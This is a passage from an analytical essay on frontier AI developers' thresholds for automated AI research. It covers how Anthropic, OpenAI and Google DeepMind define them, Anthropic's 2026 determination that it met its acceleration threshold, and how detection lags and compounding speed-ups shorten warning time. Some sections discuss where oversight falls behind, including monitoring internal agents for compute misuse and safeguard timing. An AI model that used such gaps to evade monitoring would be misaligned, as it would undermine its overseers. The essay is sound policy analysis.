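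| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Rate | Depends on the reading of the baseline, and on whether further acceleration seems likely |
| OpenAI High | Level, measured by effect on researchers | Very probably |
| OpenAI Critical, superhuman research scientist | Level | No |
| OpenAI Critical, a generation in a fifth of the time | Rate | No, since each generation would still take half the 2024 time |
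| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Rate | Probably, since a doubling is hard to describe as insubstantial |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Level | No |

OpenAI's definition of its High level does not mention the pace of progress, but AI probably could not account for most of a doubling in that pace if it helped each researcher less than one good assistant would.

Anthropic's rate threshold is the hardest to apply, even though the company had a doubling in mind when it wrote it. Under the first condition, Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without significant AI contributions. By the calculation used earlier for METR's figures, the company in the example is moving only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, and it would have to reach 2.4 times its old pace to meet the condition.

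On a looser reading, the expected rate is just the continuation of the old trend, and a pace of 2 is enough. This seems more likely to be what Anthropic meant, because the third condition requires it to check whether the doubling came from AI or from things like more staff and compute. There would be little need for that check if the baseline already allowed for them. Still, a company near the threshold could honestly conclude either that it had crossed it or that it had not.

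The word "expect" in Anthropic's threshold may matter more than the choice of reading. Anthropic can meet the threshold by forecasting a doubling, so a company at 1.7 times whose next models will be much better at research could already be over it. OpenAI's rate indicator and Google DeepMind's acceleration level instead depend on acceleration that has already happened.

### Whether the thresholds come too late

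A common objection to OpenAI's lagging indicator is that it would trigger only after the event it is supposed to warn about. If OpenAI takes "several months" to mean six, it will have progressed at five times the 2024 pace for half a year before the indicator is met. The critics are right that this amounts to 2.5 years of progress at the 2024 pace. Six months of that progress would have happened anyway, so the speedup adds two years' worth. If each model generation took four weeks, six would fit into that half-year.

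The figure depends on what "several" means. Three months at five times the normal pace would give 15 months of progress. The figure also leaves out the period before the pace reached five times normal. Progress would presumably have passed through two, three and four times normal first, and OpenAI has no rate threshold for those lower speeds.

OpenAI can point to two defences in its wording. The first is the leading indicator, because OpenAI could identify a superhuman research agent by testing it, long before several months of results were in. This defence works only if such an agent causes the acceleration. Anthropic staff told METR that their gains came mainly from AI assistance, and many good assistants might greatly speed up research even if none of them counted as a superhuman scientist.

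The other defence of requiring sustained progress is that short bursts are misleading. Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration in April 2026 rose from about twofold to more than fourfold when the company started the trend one model later. A fivefold threshold that did not require progress to be sustained might well have produced a false alarm in a year like that.

A company could instead set a lower threshold, such as 1.5 times the baseline rate, and respond to it with more frequent tests rather than a halt, so that false alarms would cause little disruption. Anthropic's twofold threshold is much closer to this level than OpenAI's fivefold one, but Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold below it.

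### Whether anyone can measure them

Anthropic accepts much of the criticism that rate thresholds are hard to measure. It wrote in the July changelog that its threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". By then it had reworded the definition twice in just over three months.

Measurement is also slow. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic says much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. A benchmark trend steepens only after researchers have done the work, trained the models and tested them. By the time the trend is convincing, the company has been working at the faster pace for months.

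The problem with level thresholds is that models can do well on every available test of research skill without being able to do the job. Anthropic's statements from early 2026 show that it had this problem with the entry-level threshold. A rate threshold at least measures the outcome people care about, but estimates of the rate have large errors. METR's plausible range for Anthropic was about 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, which includes values far below and far above the threshold.

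Anthropic has responded by lowering the standard of proof. It needs only to find it "plausible" that automation is causing the doubling, and it may act on a forecast. That seems the right way for a safety threshold to handle uncertainty, since the acceleration would be well under way by the time there was proof. But an outsider can hardly ever show that Anthropic was wrong, because reasonable people can disagree about what is plausible and a forecast isn't based on a test result.

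### Who decides that a company has crossed one

Each company judges for itself whether it has met its thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the employee in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, give final approval to risk reports. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors.

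So the people who decide whether the company has crossed a threshold can also propose to change it. Critics have complained about such changes before. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported in 2025 that a spokesperson, when asked about a promise from the original policy, replied that the 2023 text was outdated. Anthropic had recorded the change in a marked-up PDF but had not highlighted it in its main version history. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the 2026 rewrite, one critic recalled that many Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and said outsiders should hold the company to it.

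The 2026 rewrite dropped the commitment to pause, so crossing the threshold is now mainly a reason to carry out planned security, monitoring and testing measures.

This weakens the threshold, but it also reduces the incentive that Williams and Freund saw in the old policy to avoid declaring that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic made its November announcement under the policy with the weaker consequences.

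Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge, but it points out that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing its risk reports, and it calls its use of outside reviewers an experiment. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an external review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated research threshold.

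The definition of "highly capable" fits the level route well, since a model either can or cannot replace the staff. It fits the rate route badly, because the duties attach to models while the trigger is a rate. If Anthropic meets the threshold because of its overall pace and what it expects from future models, it may not have identified any existing model as highly capable. Read literally, the rule for compulsory review might then not apply, though Anthropic could still commission a review and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one.

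### The entry-level threshold in early 2026

The first sign of difficulty came from a level threshold, Anthropic's AI R&D-4. The March 2025 thresholds still applied when Anthropic published a report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Anthropic determined that the model could not fully automate entry-level research work and so did not cross AI R&D-4. But it admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were more subjective than it would like.

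Anthropic had anticipated that it might be unclear whether a model had crossed the threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It kept that promise with its report on Opus 4.6. This was a reasonable way to handle an unclear result, because the company did most of what a crossing would have required without having to settle whether one had occurred.

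Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The timing invites suspicion because a model was close to the lower of the old policy's two thresholds, which the new policy dropped. Dropping it removed a public commitment that would have applied well before a doubling of progress. Anthropic must still write about sabotage, because the new policy requires regular risk reports that cover all publicly deployed models.

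### From "not met" to "met"

Through the summer of 2026, Anthropic continued to say that its pace had not doubled, but in a report that SiliconANGLE covered, it wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Zinner reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold in its August risk report. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, although it thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

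METR read the unredacted report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Using Anthropic's footnote, that would be a yearly scale-up of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, a difference far smaller than any plausible measurement error. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but said that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

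In its September system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said it had not found a sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law required it to describe the risks to investors in a registration statement. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* dates the first public version of that statement to 26 October and an amended version to 2 November. In the October version, as Zinner quotes it, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after the fact. In the November version, it added that this had already happened.

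In the 2 November version, Anthropic also warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 警示：AI 递归自我改进（RSI）近在眼前*, a Chinese report on the filing, Anthropic based this warning on internal measurements and on what it expected from its next models. It said that it had not found any current model to be over the threshold and that it was still assessing the data. It also said it did not intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

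METR published its study three days later. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. This was her personal judgement, but it applied Anthropic's own definition to the most detailed outside evidence available.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Zinner, the company said in the system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

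A second amendment followed on 10 November. Zinner, whose article lists a bot as co-author, quotes Anthropic as having determined that "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models". Anthropic also cited its overall rate of progress and said the decision did not rest on its observations of current models. It removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article that relies on Gizmodo, gives the same account of the change between the two amendments.

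### How to read the November determination

The system card of 9 November and the filing of 10 November are compatible, despite appearing to conflict, because Anthropic assessed one model in the card and the company's pace and direction in the filing. The level route still did not apply, since no model could replace the staff, so Anthropic used the rate route, which allows for expectations.

The threshold that Anthropic said it might soon meet concerns a doubled pace of progress, so meeting it would not mean that Anthropic has AI that improves itself without people. Some coverage blurred this distinction, such as an IT之家 headline saying that recursive self-improvement was close. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its successor without human involvement but might be able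 to in the near future.

It is also unclear what changed in the eight days between "may imminently meet" and "have met". METR's study appeared in between and may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic did not cite it in the passages Zinner quotes. National Law Review notes that companies sometimes revise these documents to answer questions from the US securities regulator, and sometimes because of new business developments or their own disclosure choices. Playtech describes the decision as a reassessment of risk that does not necessarily reflect a recent technical discovery.

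A prospectus has to disclose risks, but it is also meant to sell shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that, in the same amendment, Anthropic set a price range that would value the company at up to about $1.02 trillion. A sceptic could say that warning investors about extremely powerful future models is a way to advertise them. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement as its core business plan and claims that it would lose to its rivals without it.

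The law also encourages disclosure, because investors can sue if a company leaves out a serious risk it knew about. Both incentives make it easier for Anthropic to say the threshold has been reached, so the filing is weaker evidence than it would be if the admission had gone against the company's interests. METR's study is better evidence that Anthropic's progress has become much faster, since METR had no shares to sell and had expected a smaller change.

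Outsiders cannot check the forecast. According to Zinner, Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models the forecast covers, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the things Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating. Zinner also found no separate announcement, in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, of the determination that the company had met one of its most important safety thresholds.

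The expectation clause is supposed to let Anthropic act before a doubling shows up in its results, and formally Anthropic did so. But it was only slightly early at best, because METR had already used the company's private figures to put the acceleration at 1.97 in the summer. METR thought it plausible, but less likely than not, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. If it had, the company took 118 days to recognise it, enough time at twice the normal pace for nearly eight months of baseline progress.

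## How compounding shortens the time between tiers

Taking months to recognise a doubled pace does little harm if the next threshold is years away. It does more harm when thresholds arrive faster, because safeguards take time to build. Whether a developer has them ready depends on three quantities:

- The safety buffer is the progress left before the next threshold.
- The detection lag is the time between a change inside the company and someone confirming it.
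- The warning time is the time between detecting that a threshold is near and crossing it.

### The gaps between thresholds

Suppose a developer's thresholds are 24 months apart at the baseline rate of progress. This spacing is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that real thresholds are evenly spaced. If AI doubles the rate and it then holds steady, the gap falls to 12 months.

Now suppose the speed-up compounds. It starts at 1 and doubles every 12 months, so after t months the company is moving at 2^(t/12) times the baseline rate. By month T it has made this many months of baseline progress:

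(12 / ln 2) × (2^(T/12) − 1)

Setting this equal to 24, 48 and 72 puts the first three thresholds at about months 15, 23 and 28, so the gaps are about 15, 8 and 5 months.

The table compares this case with four others. All the figures are illustrations, in rounded months.

| What happens to the speed-up | First gap | Second gap | Third gap | Month of third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
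| Jumps to 2 and stays there | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 15 | 8 | 5 | 28 |
| Rises to 2 over a year, then stays there | 15 | 12 | 12 | 39 |
| Rises to 2 over a year, then fades to 1 over the next | 16 | 22 | 24 | 61 |

In the last three rows, the developer reaches the first threshold at almost the same time. A developer that has crossed only that threshold can't tell from how long that took which row it is in, and the next threshold could be 8 months away or 22.

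If safeguards take a year to build, a developer at the baseline rate can wait until halfway through each gap to start building them. With a constant twofold speed-up, it has to start the day it crosses the previous threshold. With compounding, it has to start building the third threshold's safeguards in month 16, when its models are still almost two tiers below that threshold. By month 21 it would be building safeguards for the second, third and fourth thresholds at once, although Anthropic has found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

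A year is a reasonable guess for how long it takes to put moderately demanding safeguards in place. Anthropic defined ASL-3 in September 2023, outlined its planned safeguards in October 2024 and activated them in May 2025. Activation came 20 months after the definition and seven months after the outline, but many of the security measures were already in place by October 2024.

Harder safeguards may take longer. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking. It concluded that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, and that protecting software from the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort. In the compounding case, a safeguard that takes two years to prepare would be ready for the second threshold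 only if the developer started work on it at least a month before the speed-up began.

### If the speed-up fades

A speed-up may fade if easy improvements run out or if it came from a burst of spending. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with more compute than the trend would predict. Later models might then improve more slowly, though perhaps still faster than the old trend. Todd also thought in the spring that the jump might reflect an increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

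If eight months of progress happened in two months, every later threshold would arrive six months earlier. If the pace then returned to normal, the next gap between thresholds would be 18 months instead of 24, and later gaps would be 24 months again.

Compute growth has become a less convincing explanation for the acceleration over the year as a whole. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. The acceleration could still fade for other reasons, such as low returns to research.

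Progress can also speed up without either compounding or fading. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. If thresholds were 24 months apart at the old pace, they would be a steady 8 to 12 months apart at the faster one, and the jump would shorten the first gap further.

Even when compounding fades, as in the table's last row, the third threshold still arrives 11 months early. But a developer that had planned for compounding to continue would have its safeguards ready 33 months before it needed them, after paying for them and perhaps slowing its own research.

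The table starts from a speed-up of 1, but Anthropic may already be well past that. If a company starts at twice the baseline rate and doubles its speed-up every 12 months, the gaps between tiers would be about 9, 6 and 4 months.

### How long a safety buffer lasts

Anthropic's 2023 policy includes a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, Anthropic's example of normal progress, the buffer lasts log 6 / log 9 of a year, or about 10 months. It lasts 5 months at twice that exponential rate and 2 months at five times the rate.

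The developer does not get all of that time as warning, because a model may reach the warning level just after a test:

warning time = (buffer in baseline months ÷ speed-up) − detection lag

The 2023 policy requires a test when effective compute has quadrupled or three months have passed, whichever comes first. At the baseline rate, effective compute takes nearly eight months to quadruple, so the three-month limit triggers the test. At five times that rate, it quadruples in about six weeks and triggers a test before the three months are up.

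The table shows the shortest warning in each case, if the tests themselves take no time.

| Speed-up | Sixfold buffer lasts | Shortest warning under the 2023 rule | Shortest warning if tests come every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 2 months | None: the test comes 1 month too late |
| 5 | 2 months | 2 weeks | None: the test comes 4 months too late |

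Doubling the rate of progress halves the buffer, but under the 2023 rule it cuts the warning time by more than two-thirds, because the three-month wait stays the same. If the tests take another month, a developer progressing at twice the baseline rate has one month left.

All of this assumes a sixfold buffer, but Anthropic admitted in an October 2024 review that it couldn't confidently establish that the buffer was that large. It also disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as keeping the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much ability, but if they hid as much as a doubling of effective compute would add, the true buffer was only threefold. That would last six months at the baseline rate and three months at twice that rate.

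Anthropic also wrote in the review that "quantitative predictions" of the buffer might become necessary later. A compounding speed-up would make these predictions necessary but also harder, because the developer would have to predict the pace of progress as well as the remaining distance.

### From quarterly tests to periodic reports

Anthropic has also changed how often it runs tests. Its last round under the 2023 rule finished three days late, and Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests.

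From October 2024, Anthropic had to carry out a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements to a model after its main training. This gave teams more time at the baseline rate of progress, but the fourfold trigger still brought assessments closer together as progress sped up. At twice the baseline rate, effective compute quadruples in under four months.

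The policy that took effect in February 2026 relies more on elapsed time. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and doesn't shorten that interval when effective compute grows faster. In six months, effective compute grows threefold at the baseline rate, well within the old sixfold buffer. At twice that rate, it grows ninefold. Six months of growth exceeds the old buffer once progress is about 1.6 times as fast as the baseline.

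Besides Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

The 30-day rule has two weaknesses when progress is fast. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination, so the rule doesn't limit how long Anthropic may take to notice the risk. The rule also doesn't cover an internal model whose only new danger is in biology.

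Regular reports can also fall behind the models. Since July 2026, each report has covered the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic's August report covered models as of 15 July. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. The next regular report was due between mid-November and February.

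### How long a speed-up can go unconfirmed

METR dates Anthropic's faster pace from October 2025 and published its findings in November 2026. A year at 1.9 times the old pace equals about 23 months of progress at the old pace. If thresholds were 24 months apart at the old pace, the company would have moved almost the full distance from one to the next before an outside organisation confirmed that it had sped up.

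Even then, the amount of progress was uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, implies 18 to 34 months of baseline progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the study, reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. On that range, Anthropic would have made 13 to 35 months of baseline progress in the year.

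Anthropic had more information than the public did. According to Brinsa, the private version of its August report put the central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR's doubts about the threshold became public only in November, nearly four months after the date the report covered.

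Part of the detection lag comes from waiting for data. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and its researchers accept that progress has sped up once scores are 6 points above the old trend. That threshold is fairly low, since a jump of about that size with Mythos Preview did not settle the question.

At a constant speed-up of 1.25, the company would take about 19 months to gain 6 extra points. At a speed-up of 2, it would take about 5 months, and at a speed-up of 5, only about 5 weeks, if it finished a model in that time. Larger speed-ups are therefore easier to detect, while the company can make two years' worth of baseline progress before a small one is confirmed.

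A compounding speed-up is small at first, so it can go unnoticed until it is large. If the speed-up starts at 1 and doubles every 12 months, scores take about eleven and a half months to rise 6 points above the old trend. By then, the company is progressing at nearly twice the baseline rate. It would reach the first threshold in another three and a half months and the second in eleven and a half, so safeguards that take a year would be late for both if work on them started only then.

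Other parts of the lag depend on people. METR spent 11 weeks on its investigation. In that time, a company progressing at twice the baseline rate could make five months of baseline progress. AI might speed up some of the analysis, but reviewers would then have to trust the AI's work. Anthropic's research tests also add to the lag because they are saturated, so their scores don't change however fast the models improve.

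### Which thresholds come forward

Faster AI research can bring every other threshold closer. In 2025, Transformer cited an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could make progress 2 to 20 times faster. If progress were 20 times faster, thresholds that would otherwise be 24 months apart would be about five weeks apart.

But the thresholds would not all move by the same amount. Suppose a developer expects its cyber and biology thresholds in 24 months. Progress towards the cyber threshold depends entirely on software, while half the remaining progress in biology depends on laboratory results that AI can't speed up. The effect would be:

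- At twice the baseline rate, the cyber threshold arrives in 12 months and the biology threshold in 18.
- At five times the baseline rate, they arrive in about 5 and 14 months.

The even split for biology is invented, but any dependence on slow experiments would separate the two dates. The developer might therefore need its defences against cyberattacks long before its other defences.

Physical production also affects how long a developer has to correct a missed threshold. A well-resourced team that used a model in place of a leading specialist would still have to make, test and spread a biological weapon. Someone using a model for a cyberattack may need little more than computers, so the developer has less time to correct a missed cyber threshold.

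The misalignment threshold could move the most, because it depends partly on how heavily people rely on AI systems and how much sensitive access those systems have. A company that speeds up its research by delegating more of it to AI increases both, even before it has a more capable model.

Clymer and colleagues proposed an early threshold for this problem. A company reaches it when giving up AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. If all staff are equally productive, this means that the agents more than double productivity. Some estimates already put Anthropic above the threshold, although others are lower and the survey evidence is weak.

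Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to have robust tools, by the time they reached this threshold, for detecting AI agents that misuse computing power. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed complete logs of its critical AI development as a goal, so it may have reached the threshold before finishing one of the main safeguards. However, Clymer and colleagues offered their thresholds as a way to agree on goals and did not intend them to trigger action.

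### Work that does not speed up equally

Clymer and colleagues use the term "adaptation lag" for the general problem of safety and governance measures falling behind rapidly changing capabilities. AI can reduce the lag by helping build safeguards, but some of the work is hard to speed up.

Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 security included work that AI could help with, such as scanning software for weaknesses, analysing logs and reviewing code. But they also called for buying trustworthy hardware, sweeping offices for surveillance devices and setting up a programme to deal with insider threats. People have to do much of this work, and a supplier won't deliver hardware sooner because a model has improved.

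Suppose a year-long security project needs four months of software work and eight months of purchasing, construction and vetting, and the two can't overlap. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, the project still takes about eight and a half months. That fits within the 12-month gap under a constant twofold speed-up but not the 5-month gap under compounding. The developer would have to start the physical work before it knew exactly which attackers the next tier's security should withstand.

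Public institutions have similar limits. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025 as an annual publication. That October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were already publishing an update. Between January and August, the length of task that the best systems could complete in half of their attempts had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

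If the rate of progress doubled, an annual report would have to cover two years of progress at the baseline rate. Issuing reports more often is one of the easier changes an institution can make, but a government that needs new legal powers must first pass a law. Clymer and colleagues think some governments may need such powers to intervene in time. They also found in 2025 that the American and British AI safety institutes tested models only before external release and had no way to track those that companies used internally. By the time an institute tests a model, that model may therefore have already helped to build the next one.

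### Current forecasts

Forecasters disagree by more than two decades, partly because they are forecasting different things.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May survey of the institute's expert panel. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

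AI could take over most AI research long before it met that standard. The panel's dates could therefore be right even if AI crosses a self-improvement threshold in the 2020s, and they are little help in deciding when a developer needs safeguards for that threshold. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

OpenAI has a narrower goal. According to The Indian Express, it aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can make further progress on deep learning and alignment. This is a company target rather than a neutral forecast, and OpenAI benefits if investors believe it.

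The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The best models reached a horizon of about 16 hours in spring 2026. Five more doublings would bring it to about 520 hours, or three months of full-time work. At the estimated pace, that would take 20 to 23 months, until around the start of 2028. At the 2019 to 2025 average of one doubling every seven months, it would take until early 2029.

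*Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (Exame, 2026) reports on a paper by more than 20 researchers, who say that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations assume that success on well-specified tasks carries over to real research, which METR considers uncertain.

The shortest timeline comes from Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She argues that if the acceleration found by METR compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra took no part in METR's study and did not see the unredacted version.

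Cotra starts by asking how much help researchers would need for overall progress to double. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, so speeding up algorithmic progress by a given factor takes the square of that factor in labour, or about 4 to 9 times as much. Because faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, she arrives at a current uplift of perhaps 10, close to the 12 that staff at Anthropic report.

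The earlier calculation in which a twelvefold uplift made progress only about 1.5 times as fast used a weight of one-third for labour instead of one-half, and a smaller share of overall progress for software. Labour's weight affects the forecast because better AI increases labour more directly than it increases other inputs, so the feedback loop is stronger when progress depends more on labour.

Forecasters also differ because they disagree about the size of the uplift. One who accepts a tenfold uplift will expect more from the next few models than one who thinks it is twofold. The Redwood Research post that doubted Anthropic's fourfold figure promised in its title to radically shorten its author's timelines if the figure proved true.

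Cotra's one-year extrapolation, which she calls naive, also depends heavily on how quickly the speed-up grows. If the speed-up starts at a factor of 2 and doubles every 12 months, the next year brings about 35 months of baseline progress. If it doubles every three months instead, the year brings nearly 11 years of baseline progress. METR's public data show that the pace changed, but they are barely enough to distinguish between these two cases.

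### What the forecasts mean for safeguards

Each milestone in the table serves as the deadline for a developer's safeguards, and the calculation runs backwards from that date. Todd's extrapolation, which appears in Mowshowitz, is based on the share of research that Claude leads.

| Basis | Milestone | Approximate date | Latest start for one-year safeguards | Latest start for two-year safeguards |
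|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, naive extrapolation | Superintelligence | November 2027 | November 2026 | November 2025 |
| Todd's extrapolation | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 | End of 2026 | End of 2025 |
| AI Futures doubling time | Three-month tasks | Start of 2028 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2026 |
| OpenAI's target | An AI researcher | March 2028 | March 2027 | March 2026 |
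| Extrapolations reported by Exame | Months-long research projects | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AGI in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 | 2049 | 2048 |

Every date except the Forecasting Research Institute's implies that developers should already have started on safeguards that take two years. The dates also overstate the time available, because they mark the end of the process, when an AI can replace researchers. A developer might cross a rate threshold well before then, along with several of the thresholds that faster research brings closer.

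Even near-term forecasts can be wrong by enough to disrupt work on safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If thresholds are 24 months apart at the baseline rate, a developer planning for a speed-up of 1.3 would expect to reach the next one in about 18 months. Suppose it planned to start a year of work on safeguards in month 6. At the twofold pace METR found, it would reach the threshold in month 12, with that work half finished.

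## Ways to build tiers that allow for compounding

A developer that reaches a threshold with its safeguards half finished either started work on them too late or got there too soon. Better forecasts, earlier warnings and advance preparation help developers start that work earlier. The alternative is to hold models back until the safeguards are ready.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September for holding back so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Both his company, Anthropic, and OpenAI published proposals for doing so on 30 November, about three weeks after Anthropic said it had met its acceleration threshold.

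### Choosing the tier by forecast

Under this design, a developer estimates how capable a model will be at the end of training and applies the safeguards for that level from the first day of the run. As in the earlier comparison with flu research, the aim is to protect the model from theft before anyone has finished testing it.

The design helps only if the forecast is good. Developers can predict some things about a large training run from smaller ones, especially how well the finished model will predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, posted on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal figures for these predictions.

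Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that developers kept out of its training. Lower scores are better. On the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company has since reached scores below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the newest models at least 45%.

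Those small steps separate models with very different abilities, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

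A developer could forecast its next model's score accurately and still choose the wrong tier. It can reduce this risk by treating a score well outside the explored range as grounds for the stricter tier, even if it can't name the ability it is worried about. But every leading model goes a little beyond the last one, so the rule needs a minimum distance from the explored range, and there is no good basis yet for choosing it.

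### Setting a warning line below the threshold

A developer can also set a threshold below the dangerous one and start preparing when a model reaches it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, published a sketch of how to choose the tests. The developer first designs demanding "limit evals", which come close to the real danger, and then uses them to design tests that are easier to run. These are meant to be chosen so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit evals too.

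Passing quick tests is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, as Anthropic found when its models passed most of its quick biology tests. Once every new model passes the quick tests, the developer has to run the demanding test on each one, and faster progress means more models to test.

For AI research, Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code AI agents write on their own, whether they can do tasks that take people weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. Staff reports have since proved a poor measure of how much the agents help, but a rough measure may be enough for a warning threshold.

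Deciding how far below the real threshold to set the line is harder. The distance has to cover the progress the developer makes while it notices the warning and builds the safeguards. Suppose noticing takes two months and building takes twelve. At the baseline rate, the developer makes 14 months of progress in that time. At double that rate, it makes 28 months' worth of baseline progress, and if the rate starts at double the baseline and then doubles every year, it makes about 43.

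If thresholds are 24 months apart at the baseline rate, as in the earlier examples, the warning for one tier would have to come before models reached the tier below. For a company moving that fast, setting a warning line amounts to committing to prepare in advance.

### Testing when models improve

A calendar deadline takes no account of how much models have improved since the last test, unlike the compute trigger in Anthropic's older policies.

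*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin to train a new frontier model and each time they begin to use one internally, according to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). A company that trained a new frontier model every month and used each one internally would have to complete 24 assessments a year.

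If progress triggers the tests, the developer cannot measure it by compute alone, which would miss gains from more efficient methods. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better guide to progress than compute, because they think efficiency gains make up a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

But perplexity is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out advances made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists this among the weaknesses Pachocki acknowledges. A model that later learns to reason step by step can become far more capable while its score stays the same.

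More frequent tests can be rushed, as Anthropic found with its three-month interval. To avoid this, a developer could run quick automated tests after every measured step and start a full assessment only when a result changes sharply. It should also keep a calendar deadline to catch whatever its measure of progress misses. Even with a perfect schedule, the developer only learns which safeguards it needs, and someone still has to build them.

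### Preparing a tier or two ahead

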